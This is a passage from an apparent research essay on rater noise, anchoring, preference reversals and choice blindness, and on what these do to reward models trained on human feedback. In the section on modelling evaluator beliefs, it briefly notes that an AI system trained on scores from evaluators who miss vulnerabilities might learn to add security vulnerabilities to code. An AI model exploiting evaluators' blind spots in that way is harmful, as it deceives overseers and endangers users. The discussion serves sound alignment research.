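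Few real chains of reasoning are this fragile. In the Notre-Dame example, Armstrong could misjudge the firefighters' ages without changing his verdict. People who check their work also catch some of their mistakes. This model fits best when a question has nested conditions, as some hypothetical questions do.

### When considerations average out

Now suppose the person averages the considerations that come to mind. Each consideration favours option A or option B with some strength, and the strengths have a mean of 0.3 in favour of A and a standard deviation of 1. A single consideration favours A 62% of the time. Averaging *n* independent considerations divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so the chance of choosing A is Φ(0.3√*n*), where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. This chance rises to 82% with nine considerations and 93% with 25.

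This is close to the account in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992), in which most people hold considerations on both sides of an issue and average the ones they sample. If 80% of someone's considerations are liberal and they answer from just one, they will give the liberal answer in 80% of interviews, so their answers vary even though the mix stays the same.

A 1987 American election study asked people twice, a month apart, about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Interviewers also recorded what the questions brought to mind. In May, one teacher wanted more spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. People whose remarks in both interviews all favored the same side repeated their answer in 73% to 96% of cases, depending on the question,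 compared with 50% to 63% for people whose remarks were evenly split.

If people answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind, making them think of more considerations should also make their answers more stable. Zaller and Feldman tested this and did not find it. They had a random half of the participants say what the main phrases of each question meant to them before answering. Among the least politically aware, the correlation between May and June answers on job guarantees was 0.45 for people who had to think first and 0.68 for people who answered straight away. The most aware showed no consistent difference. But only the people who answered straight away had an explicit option to say that the issue did not interest them. Among the less aware, 38% of the people given this option gave no opinion, compared with 4% of those who had to think first, so many people with weak views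 were missing from the group that answered straight away.

The teacher suggests another reason why extra thought might not help. Considerations that come to mind in one sitting tend to resemble each other, and in this study conflict within a single interview barely predicted who would change their answer. Suppose a person's mood in each sitting shifts every consideration by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 25 considerations, the chance of choosing A is then 71% instead of 93%, and unlimited thought in one sitting could not raise it above 73%. Five short sittings on different days might help more than one long one.

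Some evidence suggests that more time makes answers more stable when time limits are very short. *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, a PPC Land news report on survey research, describes an experiment that randomly assigned time limits. When people had two seconds, about 50% of answers changed when the question was repeated, compared with 26% when they had six. The same research found that answers to complex questions were much less stable than answers to simple ones, as we would expect if they depend on a chain of reasoning. But it measured complexity by how long people took, so the complex questions may also have been ones where the options were closer. The improvement from two to six seconds may simply come from letting people finish reading, and it is little evidence of what would happen if they had twenty minutes instead of one.

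Zaller later wrote in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that the core of his theory remained sound, but that he had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. He said he had given too little weight to opinions that people hold firmly but may be unable to express in a survey. Averaging more of what a person can say would not recover those opinions.

### An anchor that shifts every consideration

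If an irrelevant number on the page shifts every consideration by −0.5, the mean moves from 0.3 in favour of A to 0.2 in favour of B.

| Considerations | Chooses A, no anchor | Agreement, no anchor | Chooses A, with anchor | Agreement, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 53% | 42% | 51% |
| 9 | 82% | 70% | 27% | 60% |
| 25 | 93% | 88% | 16% | 73% |

With 25 considerations, the anchored person gives the wrong answer about 84% of the time. When asked the same question again, they give the same answer 73% of the time, up from 51% when they relied on one consideration. A researcher who looked only at this consistency would think that the extra reasoning had helped, even though it made the answers less accurate.

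This depends on the anchor being stronger than the person's underlying preference. An anchor of −0.2 would leave a mean of 0.1 in favour of A, and weighing 25 considerations instead of one would still raise the chance of choosing A from 54% to 69%. Thinking longer makes a person more likely to choose whichever option the average favours, so anchors do the most damage when the choice is close.

The anchor's effect also depends on how many considerations it shifts. If it shifts only the first of the 25, it moves the average by 0.02 and the person still chooses A 92% of the time. Laboratory experiments show that anchors affect judgements, but for long reasoning we would also need to know whether the effect fades as people bring in more considerations or extends to all of them.

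### From agreement to error rates

Researchers can observe agreement but usually not *p*, so they have to work backwards. If agreement is *a*, solving the formula above for the larger value of *p* gives

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 68% gives √0.36 = 0.6 and therefore *p* = 0.80. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* works with the share of people who change their answer, so the equivalent figure there would be 32%. (Ten sessions with exactly eight matching answers gave 64% earlier, because no session counts as a match with itself.)

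The calculation assumes that all questions are equally noisy. Agreement would also be 68% if a person always gave the same answer to 36% of the questions and tossed a coin for the other 64%. That person would give their usual answer 68% of the time on average, and other mixtures fall between 68% and 80%. A developer should treat the two cases differently, since every answer is fairly informative if the questions are equally noisy, but most answers are worthless in the coin-toss case. Asking a third time does not tell the cases apart, because 52% of questions would get three matching answers in either case. If each question were asked four times, all four answers would match on 41% of questions in the equally noisy case and 44% in the coin-toss case, a difference that only a large survey would detect.

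The formula also doesn't show whether a person's usual answer is right. For the anchored person with 73% agreement, it gives 0.84, but their usual answer is wrong, so 0.84 is their error rate.

### Why near-ties are unstable

The Bradley-Terry model puts the noise in the choice itself. Many researchers add a *rationality parameter*, written β, to the formula given earlier. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a general version, which for two options becomes

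P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, they almost always pick the option with the higher score. Setting β = 1 gives the original formula. In that case, if the scores differ by 3, a person asked to choose twice makes the same choice 91% of the time. If the scores differ by 0.2, the person picks the better option only 55% of the time and makes the same choice twice barely more than half the time.

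Cues also sway choices more easily when two options are nearly tied. If a cue counts half a point against the better option, people will usually choose the worse one when the gap is 0.2 points. When the gap is 3 points, the same cue only lowers the rate of choosing the better option from 95% to 92%.

Choices depend only on β multiplied by the gap, so a noisy answer to an easy question looks the same as a careful answer to a close one. This can distort a reward model even when nobody is biased. Suppose people choose something they care about 95% of the time when the question takes one step. With β fixed at 1, the fitted gap is 2.9. If the question takes ten steps of the fragile kind, they choose it 67% of the time and the fitted gap is 0.7. An AI system trained on this reward model might give it up for something with a fitted gap of 1.5 that raters judged at a glance. Collecting more answers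 would not correct the error, because it would only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise.

### What more data can repair

If the developer only needs to know which option people prefer, more data corrects for independent noise. Suppose 25 raters with the same preference each work through the ten-step chain. Each has a 67% chance of being right, but the majority is right about 97% of the time. If the 25 raters instead each average 25 considerations under the same −0.5 anchor, the majority is wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

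Randomising irrelevant details turns some of this shared bias back into noise. If half the raters see a number that shifts them by −0.5 and the other half see one that shifts them by +0.5, 58% of the answers will be right, and the majority of a large enough group will choose the preferred option. This works only for details the developer has thought to vary.

Voting also assumes that the raters want the same thing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when raters want different things, pooling their preferences produces a single score that depends partly on whom the developer sampled and how they fitted the model, rather than a neutral human preference.

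A common model of careless raters has the same limits. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who answers some items carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. In the simplest case, where careful answers are always right, a rater who pays attention to 35% of items is right 67% of the time, the same rate as a fully attentive rater working through ten fragile steps. The inattentive rater needs a reason to pay attention and the attentive one needs a simpler question, but single answers can't show which kind of rater gave them.

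Simulated raters can make a method look more robust than it is. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests robustness by adapting simulated errors from *B-Pref*, such as labels that flip with a fixed probability and choices that become more random near a threshold. These errors are independent, so success against them is weak evidence that a method would work with raters whose errors come from a shared anchor.

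### When the model of the rater is wrong

Developers could instead try to describe how people go wrong and correct for it. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming people choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, with noise but no bias, did more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a simulated person walks towards a reward at the bottom of a grid rather than one at the top. A noisily rational person would do this only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the other. But this person sees only the bottom reward because they look no more than four steps ahead, so we can't infer from the walk how the two rewards compare in size.

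Overlooked options cause a similar problem. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they could not properly assess the cheaper one. A robot that assumes they compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst option available and moves towards the opposite of what they want. A person who reasons through a long question may also miss options, and their final answer won't show that they did.

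Raters may also judge unfinished work by what they expect to come next. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people can prefer a partial attempt that has earned no reward so far because they imagine it succeeding, while the standard preference model counts only the reward already earned.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when actions vary continuously, a person can behave almost exactly as the learner's model of human behaviour assumes and still lead the learner to infer a badly wrong reward. Their proof has the person deviate from the model on precisely the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They also proved that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, under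 a condition which roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone switch to vanilla.

That guarantee helps only if the error in the model is small. Hong and colleagues measure this error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual choice probabilities are identical. If a developer doesn't know about the −0.5 anchor, the divergence is about 0.08 when the person uses one consideration and more than twenty times as large, at 1.85, when they use 25.

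*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues against using one fixed β for all feedback. It changes β for comparisons where a language model detects a likely bias, and reports better reward learning even when detection is imperfect. It also acknowledges that letting a language model override what people said risks being paternalistic. Lowering β gives a suspect answer less weight, but it can't recover the answer the person would have given without the bias.

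Most of these corrections also assume that the person doesn't change over time, a criticism that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes of earlier work on human error. A model with this assumption could not accurately represent the kidney participants who relied on fewer features as the sessions went on.

### Preferences and errors can produce the same behaviour

The anchored person leaned towards A by 0.3, but an irrelevant number shifted them by −0.5, leaving them leaning towards B by 0.2. Another person might lean towards B by 0.2 and ignore the number. Both people have the same chance of giving each answer on that page, so the developer couldn't tell which person they had even from a million answers to it.

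Mindermann and Armstrong proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns those wants into the observed behaviour *p*(*R*) and includes every bias and mistake. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce the same behaviour. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation therefore can't determine *R* from behaviour alone.

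Mindermann and Armstrong show that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Among the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, that they want to do exactly what they do, and that they want the reverse and always act in the worst way to get it. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar length, in which the person has the opposite goals and acts to defeat them.

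A realistic explanation seems to need a longer program. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly anchors affect a person and why they affect prices for chocolate more than prices for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is short.

To choose between explanations, a developer needs what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well. An experiment can show that removing the number from the page changes the answers, but calling that change the removal of an error assumes that the number should not matter. Almost everyone would accept that assumption for a page number. It is harder to say whether the interviewee who started counting working hours halfway through a comparison was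 making a mistake or correcting one.

Evidence about how someone reached an answer can help show what they want. In the paper's poker example, Alice holds a full house that only four tens can beat, and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the odds that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his manner that he has the four tens. She makes the same move in both cases, even though she wants opposite things. Knowing whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's behaviour would tell us which she wanted, provided we could tell what each step of her thinking referred to. This is a good reason to record people's reasoning along with their answers, although they may not report the steps they actually took.

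### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, avoid this impasse by assuming a good deal about the evaluator. They assume that a developer knows which features of an output matter to the evaluator and which ones the evaluator believes are present. They also assume that the evaluator's score is the sum of the believed features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. The developer can then work out those values from the scores and apply them to the features that are really there.

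In one of their examples, an evaluator doesn't notice a security vulnerability in a program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator values working code at +2 and a vulnerability at −5. They give the flawed program a score of 2 because they see only that it works. If they never notice a vulnerability in any program, their scores are consistent with any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one, and an AI system trained on those scores might learn to add vulnerabilities.

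The developer can solve this problem if the evaluator also scores a program that is otherwise the same but has a vulnerability they notice. If they score it −3, the developer can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 and correct the first program's score from 2 to −3, even though the evaluator still thinks that program is fine. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the scores determine the evaluator's values for every possible output if the combinations of features the evaluator believes they have seen are varied enough. In mathematical terms, the believed combinations have to span the real ones.

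Nobody has a complete list of the features that matter to a person, but researchers have shown that a richer model can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can. They suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model. To imitate the evaluator's blind spots, a developer might prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version. They call this part of the proposal speculative and have not tested it.

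The method corrects mistakes about what an output contains, but it assumes that people combine its features correctly. If an evaluator notices a vulnerability but an anchor makes them value it at −1, the developer will learn −1.

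## Experiments on anchoring and on preferences formed during questioning

An anchor that shifts every consideration can ruin a long chain of reasoning, but only experiments can show how strongly anchors affect people in practice. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments for more than fifty years. They often ask about gambles, chocolates or unpleasant noises because they can then give people what they choose, so people have a reason to answer carefully.

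### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with roughly equal average payouts. One bet in each pair was safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each.

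If both answers reflect how much a person values each bet, people should also put a higher price on the bet they chose. Often they did not, and most of these mismatches were in the same direction.

| Experiment | People | Long shot priced higher, when they had chosen the safe bet | Safe bet priced higher, when they had chosen the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
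| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

In the largest experiment, 127 of the 173 people contradicted themselves every time they had chosen the safe bet. They rated the strength of their preferences from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the choices they later contradicted averaged 3.1, as high as the choices they stuck to. So they were not indifferent between the bets.

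Random slips could not explain the pattern either. Suppose a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, makes mistakes at one fixed rate when choosing, and ranks the prices wrongly at another. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the safe bet comes out ahead both times and *d* the share in which the long shot does. Let *b* and *c* be the shares in which choice and price disagree, one for each direction. The error rates then cancel out, leaving

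*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

The left side cannot exceed 0.25. The largest experiment gives about 0.29, and the other two also give values above 0.25. Economists have since built models in which preferences themselves vary at random. These models can produce lopsided reversals, but only if preferences are distributed in ways that are hard to justify.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people process the bets differently depending on the question. People choosing between two bets can compare them feature by feature, but people naming a price start with the amount they could win, because it is already in dollars, and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. They usually adjust too little, which inflates the price of a long shot much more than that of a safe bet. In the experiment with buying prices, the size of the possible losses strongly affected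 which bet people chose but not which they priced higher, while the size of the possible wins affected the prices but not the choices.

One participant defended his price for a long shot by pointing out that it was less than half the amount he could win. The experimenter replied that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36. He admitted that he hadn't thought about the odds when setting the price, though he had looked at them when choosing.

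Here the price is the multi-step answer, because people start from a figure and make a series of corrections, while the choice is closer to a single comparison. The amount to win is relevant to the price, unlike a number at the top of a page, but it acts as an anchor because people don't adjust far enough from it. This doesn't prove that the choices were correct and the prices wrong, since people may also have given the odds too much weight when choosing.

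The difference matters for training reward models. If a developer fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the pooled choices from the largest experiment, the safe bet comes out ahead by 0.04 points. If the developer instead counts whichever bet got the higher price as the preferred one, the long shot comes out ahead by 2.0 points. Both results come from the same people and the same bets, so asking raters to score outputs one at a time could teach a system quite different preferences from asking them to compare two.

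### Whether care, money or experience removes the reversals

The 14 people who played for real money made each choice and named each price three times. Before the final round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. Six of them still put a higher price on the other bet every time they had chosen the safe one, and five more did so sometimes.

Lichtenstein and Slovic published a transcript of one of the interviews held afterwards. The student had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he says he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The student would then have neither bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

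The researchers interviewed 11 people. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after the researchers explained this kind of trap, and two refused, insisting that both answers expressed how they felt. It is hard to say whether the nine who changed an answer had discovered what they really preferred, because the interviewer had become more and more insistent, and people could make their answers consistent by changing either the choice or the price.

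Economists were sceptical. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They changed the design to rule out explanations such as weak incentives or confusion about the task, but the reversals persisted (Collins and James, 2015). Paying people according to their answers even seemed to make reversals more frequent, though economists have since questioned the measure used in that comparison.

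Experience with gambling did not eliminate preference reversals. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran the experiment in a Las Vegas casino. The patrons also used different strategies for choosing between bets and for pricing them, and they reversed their preferences both on bets that would lose money on average and on bets that would make money.

Markets have had more success in reducing preference reversals. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied people who answered repeatedly, with feedback, both inside and outside auctions. Collins and James credit this work with reducing the number of reversals. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals were about equally common in both directions, as noise would produce. However, bidders also see what others bid, and they may move towards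 the market price without learning anything about their own preferences.

### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

The reversals show that two kinds of question can get different answers. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) kept the question the same and changed a number that came before it. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Some of the purchases were real.

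Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. The correlation between the digits and the prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the six products. Although the students had very little idea how much the products were worth to them, more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

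Ariely and colleagues call this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. Someone may have only a price range in mind for an ordinary wine, say $5 to $30, so they could reasonably accept or refuse a suggested price of $25. If they accept, perhaps for no particular reason, they treat that answer as a precedent and value a better wine at more than $25. Their later prices are consistent with the first answer, even though that answer could easily have been different.

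The other five experiments used unpleasant sensations, mostly a high-pitched noise, because people don't know a market price for them. People heard a sample before pricing it, so they knew what they were being paid to endure. In one experiment with 132 people, some first said whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, others said whether they would for 50 cents, and the rest saw no suggested price. Everyone then set prices for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. Those who had seen 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had seen 10 cents asked for 40. Both groups asked for more for longer noises, in nearly the same proportions. Their prices did not converge over the nine rounds.

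Another 90 students priced noises ten times as long, with larger sums at stake. The researchers gave some students the shortest noise first and others the longest.

| Noise | Average price when it came first | Average price when it came last |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 600 seconds | $5.16 | $7.15 |

Before students had priced any other noise, their prices for a 100-second noise and a 600-second noise differed by only $1.38. Once they had priced a shorter or longer noise, they adjusted from that price, and the difference grew to $5.14.

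The first number people saw also kept influencing their answers after they had seen others. In one experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, each with a suggested price. The suggestions rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for half the students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the other half. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three numbers. Students who started at 90 cents and had just seen 10 still asked for more (63 cents) than those who started at 10 and had just seen 90 (45 cents).

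These results raise a difficulty for Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals, because he wants each one to be the first question the person is asked. In these experiments, the first answer was the most susceptible to an irrelevant number. Asking only first questions would stop the error from spreading to later answers, but it would not protect the first answer.

The experiments also show that preferences can form during questioning without a long chain of reasoning. Deciding how much to charge for listening to half a minute of noise takes one judgement, or perhaps two. People reason in a chain later, when they work out a new price from an old one, and their answers then become consistent.

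### How a model would read such answers

A model trained on the noise prices would learn that longer noises are worse, and it would predict a person's next price well. It would also pass a test on answers held back from that person, because those answers start from the same anchor. The data would not show that the starting level was arbitrary.

The problem appears when the model has to weigh the noise against something else. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which 53 students bid for the chance to be paid to listen to it. Students who had first considered a payment of 10 cents asked for an average of 38 cents to hear 30 seconds of noise, while those who had first considered a dollar asked for $1.32. An AI system that could spend a dollar to spare someone the noise would do so if it were trained on the second group's answers, but not if it were trained on the first group's.

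Comparisons offer some protection against anchoring. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so an anchor that raises every noise's score by the same amount cancels out when raters compare one noise with another. Students who had priced the long noises also ranked one of them against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, and the anchor, their social security numbers, had no detectable effect on the ranking. The order of the suggested prices also had no detectable effect on how many of the 44 students chose the noise over having a finger squeezed in a vise, although a sample that small could miss a fair-sized effect.

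Anchors can also affect trade-offs that don't involve money. In the last experiment, 59 people tasted a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink, and heard the noise. Half then considered a hypothetical choice between a medium-sized cup of the drink and one minute of noise, while the other half considered the same choice with three minutes of noise. Afterwards, the one-minute group would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for the three-minute group.

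A rate of exchange between two goods therefore seems easier to influence than a simple ranking. This is a worry for the kidney question, because many people could say with confidence that years of life and waiting time both matter, and that ten years of life matter more than five, but still have no firm rate for trading years of life against waiting time. Asking raters for comparisons helps only if they can make them without first settling on a rate.

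### Later experiments found weaker anchors

These results made a strong impression on economists, and some tried to repeat them. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, ran four experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They kept the basic design but held the sessions in a laboratory instead of a classroom and had a computer draw the irrelevant number.

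In the first of these, 79 students named selling prices for six products. The correlations between the random number and the price ran from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. Students with numbers in the top fifth asked for about three times as much for a financial calculator as those in the bottom fifth, but for the other five products the ratio was between 1.1 and 1.4. Ariely and colleagues had found ratios above 2 for all their products. Another 78 students named buying prices and showed no sign of anchoring. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested whether their careful explanation of the pricing procedure had reduced anchoring, but the effects stayed small when they left it out.

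Fudenberg and colleagues found no anchoring when 108 students priced simple lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found anchoring, with a correlation of 0.45, for a more complex lottery that offered a 17% chance of $287 and an 83% chance of $18.50. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that the simplicity of their lotteries may explain the difference. If so, people would be more open to anchors when a question takes more working out. But the earlier lottery was also hypothetical, so its complexity may not have been the cause.

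With 79 people, the test that Fudenberg and colleagues used would detect a true correlation of 0.2 only about 55% of the time. Their null results are therefore strong evidence against correlations as large as the original ones, but much weaker evidence against modest ones. They conclude that anchoring is real but small, partly because all six ratios for selling prices in their first experiment were above one.

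Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with annoying noises and found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. They also explained why a striking first result deserves caution. Let π be the probability that an effect is real before anyone tests for it, let α be the chance that a test reports an effect that isn't there, and let 1 − β be the chance that it detects a real one. After one positive result, the probability that the effect is real is

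(1 − β)π / ((1 − β)π + α(1 − π)).

If a surprising effect has a prior probability of π = 0.1, a positive result from a test that detects 80% of real effects and has a 5% false alarm rate raises the probability that the effect is real to 64%. A second, independent positive result would raise it to 97%, while a negative one would lower it to 27%. The formula treats an effect as either present or absent, so it doesn't apply neatly to an anchoring effect that is real but weaker than it first seemed.

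*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect overall, smaller than in the early studies. The effect tended to be larger when the anchor was not truly random and when the study took place outside a laboratory. The original experiment had both features, as it used social security numbers and took place in a classroom. Although those digits are meaningless, a third of the participants in one earlier experiment thought that such a number was informative. The effect can vanish when the number is plainly random, as it did among 316 people who priced a bottle of wine.

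Anchoring effects are more robust for factual estimates than for prices. Researchers who repeated classic anchoring experiments on factual estimates in 36 samples found stronger effects than in the original work. Many multi-step answers contain factual estimates. Armstrong's verdict on the relic depends on how likely the firefighters are to die and how many people would visit the relic. An anchor could shift those estimates, and so the verdict, even if it didn't change how much he valued lives or relics.

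### The order of moral questions

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested moral judgements, which may reveal more about moral values than prices for noise do. They gave pairs of hypothetical cases to more than 300 philosophers and to larger groups of other academics and of people outside universities. In one pair, a person can save five people from a runaway vehicle either by flipping a switch that diverts it towards one person or by pushing someone into its path. Some participants saw the switch case first, and others saw the push case first.

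Most people find the push harder to accept than the switch. Those who judged the push first were more likely to rate the two actions as equally good or bad, apparently because they carried their disapproval over to the switch. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups, even though philosophers had usually seen these cases before.

Afterwards, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about general principles, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. The order of the cases also changed which principles the philosophers endorsed. Judging a single case takes about one step, but moving from several cases to a principle takes more, and the order still had an effect after those extra steps. The philosophers may have reasoned quite well, since it makes sense for someone who has just treated the two actions as equal to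 reject a principle that says they differ.

The result raises a difficulty for Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Someone who begins with judgements that depend on the order in which they were made could end up with a consistent set of principles that also depends on that order. Rawls would have them revise the original judgements, but participants in a short online survey don't have time to do that.

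In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman again found order effects in cases like these, and found that philosophers' choices between two public health programmes depended on whether the wording described people saved or people dying. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues, or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, were no less affected. A short enforced pause with encouragement to reflect didn't reduce the effects either.

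So a developer can't assume that expert raters are immune to order effects, or rely on raters to report whether their opinions are settled. But the studies compared groups who saw the cases in different orders, so they give little evidence of how often an individual philosopher would change an answer. Philosophers may be firm about most moral questions and waver only on the unusually contested ones they like to write about.

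### Defending choices they did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues published an experiment in 2005 that tested whether people notice when someone changes their answer. The 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected face instead.

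People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*. Choosing a face is nearly a single-step judgement, and people started reasoning only afterwards, from the false premise that they had chosen the swapped-in face, so the problem did not come from long reasoning.

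Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran a similar experiment on moral opinions. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with statements about moral principles or current issues. A trick page then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that a person who had agreed that something was morally wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was acceptable. When participants went through their answers aloud, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said.

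Some of them may have been too polite to challenge a researcher holding a form with their own marks on it. But politeness can't easily explain why, in further work by the Lund group, people who had missed a swap often chose the face they had first rejected when they saw the same pair again.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to a political questionnaire. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. One group only confirmed the answers, while another also gave arguments for them. Both groups later moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week afterwards. It was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. Two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, both found this.

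If a survey had repeated the question after a week, many of these people would have agreed with the answer the researchers had planted. Their answers would have looked reliable, and they could have given reasons for them. This weakens the case for collecting reasons along with answers. A developer can still learn from reasons which considerations a person finds persuasive, but the reasons are poor evidence that those considerations produced the choice.

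### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

Paul Slovic came to see results like preference reversals as evidence of preference construction. On this view, a question's wording and the form of the answer help create the preference, so there may be no fixed preference for a better question to find. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up by Ariely and his co-authors, goes further, suggesting that people may not reliably know whether a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

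Plott, who had failed to eliminate the reversals in 1979, proposed a different view in 1996, the *discovered preference hypothesis*. In this view, people have stable preferences but need practice to find out how to act on them. They respond impulsively to a new task and make systematic mistakes, but incentives, repetition and feedback lead them to choose consistently. Later, they also learn to take other people's rational behaviour into account. The early inconsistencies would then be real, but they would reflect inexperience rather than what people want.

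People's answers can become more consistent with practice whether they are discovering preferences they already had or constructing new ones, so consistency alone doesn't show which they are doing. A better test is to give two groups different arbitrary starting points and let both practise. The groups should converge if people are discovering existing preferences, but may settle at different levels if they are constructing them.

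Ariely and colleagues' auctions come close to this test. Students bid nine times, for real money, and could see one another's bids. Bids converged within most groups, but the high-anchor groups did not move towards the low-anchor groups. To a developer watching only one group, its members would have seemed to be discovering a price. However, nine rounds in 25 minutes may be too little practice, and later experiments found smaller effects, so it is risky to conclude much from 53 students.

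Other results favour Plott. Repetition and feedback reduced preference reversals, and anchors had little effect on simple lotteries. *It's education, not gender* (Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky, 2024) found that an anchor had a larger effect on the wage people demanded for a task if they had less education and work experience. We would expect this if people learn from practice what their time is worth. It is not conclusive, because people with more experience also know more about typical wages, which is different from knowing their own preferences.

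The evidence suggests that people have some preferences before they are questioned and form others while answering. They seem to already prefer better wine and shorter noises, and irrelevant numbers do little to change these preferences. But they appear to work out on the spot how much of one good they would give up for another, unless they have traded the two before. Answering a long hypothetical question probably requires several such trade-offs at once.

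The philosophers' verdicts are not strong evidence against Plott's hypothesis, because it depends on feedback. Someone who overpays for a bet loses money and can bid less next time. A philosopher whose verdict on the runaway vehicle changes with the order of the questions loses nothing and may never learn that the order mattered. The same is true of a rater who answers a question about a hypothetical patient. Even if Plott is right about markets, most moral questions lack the feedback that would let people discover their preferences as he describes.

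## Experiments on whether reasoning makes preferences more stable

Asking raters to think harder seems sensible when nobody can tell them whether they answered well. Psychologists have tested this by randomly assigning some people to reason about things that others judge straight away. Economists have instead shown people where their own choices conflict and let them revise. The psychologists mostly found that reasoning did harm, while the economists mostly found that it helped, but they gave people different problems and measured different things.

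### Explaining a taste in jam or posters

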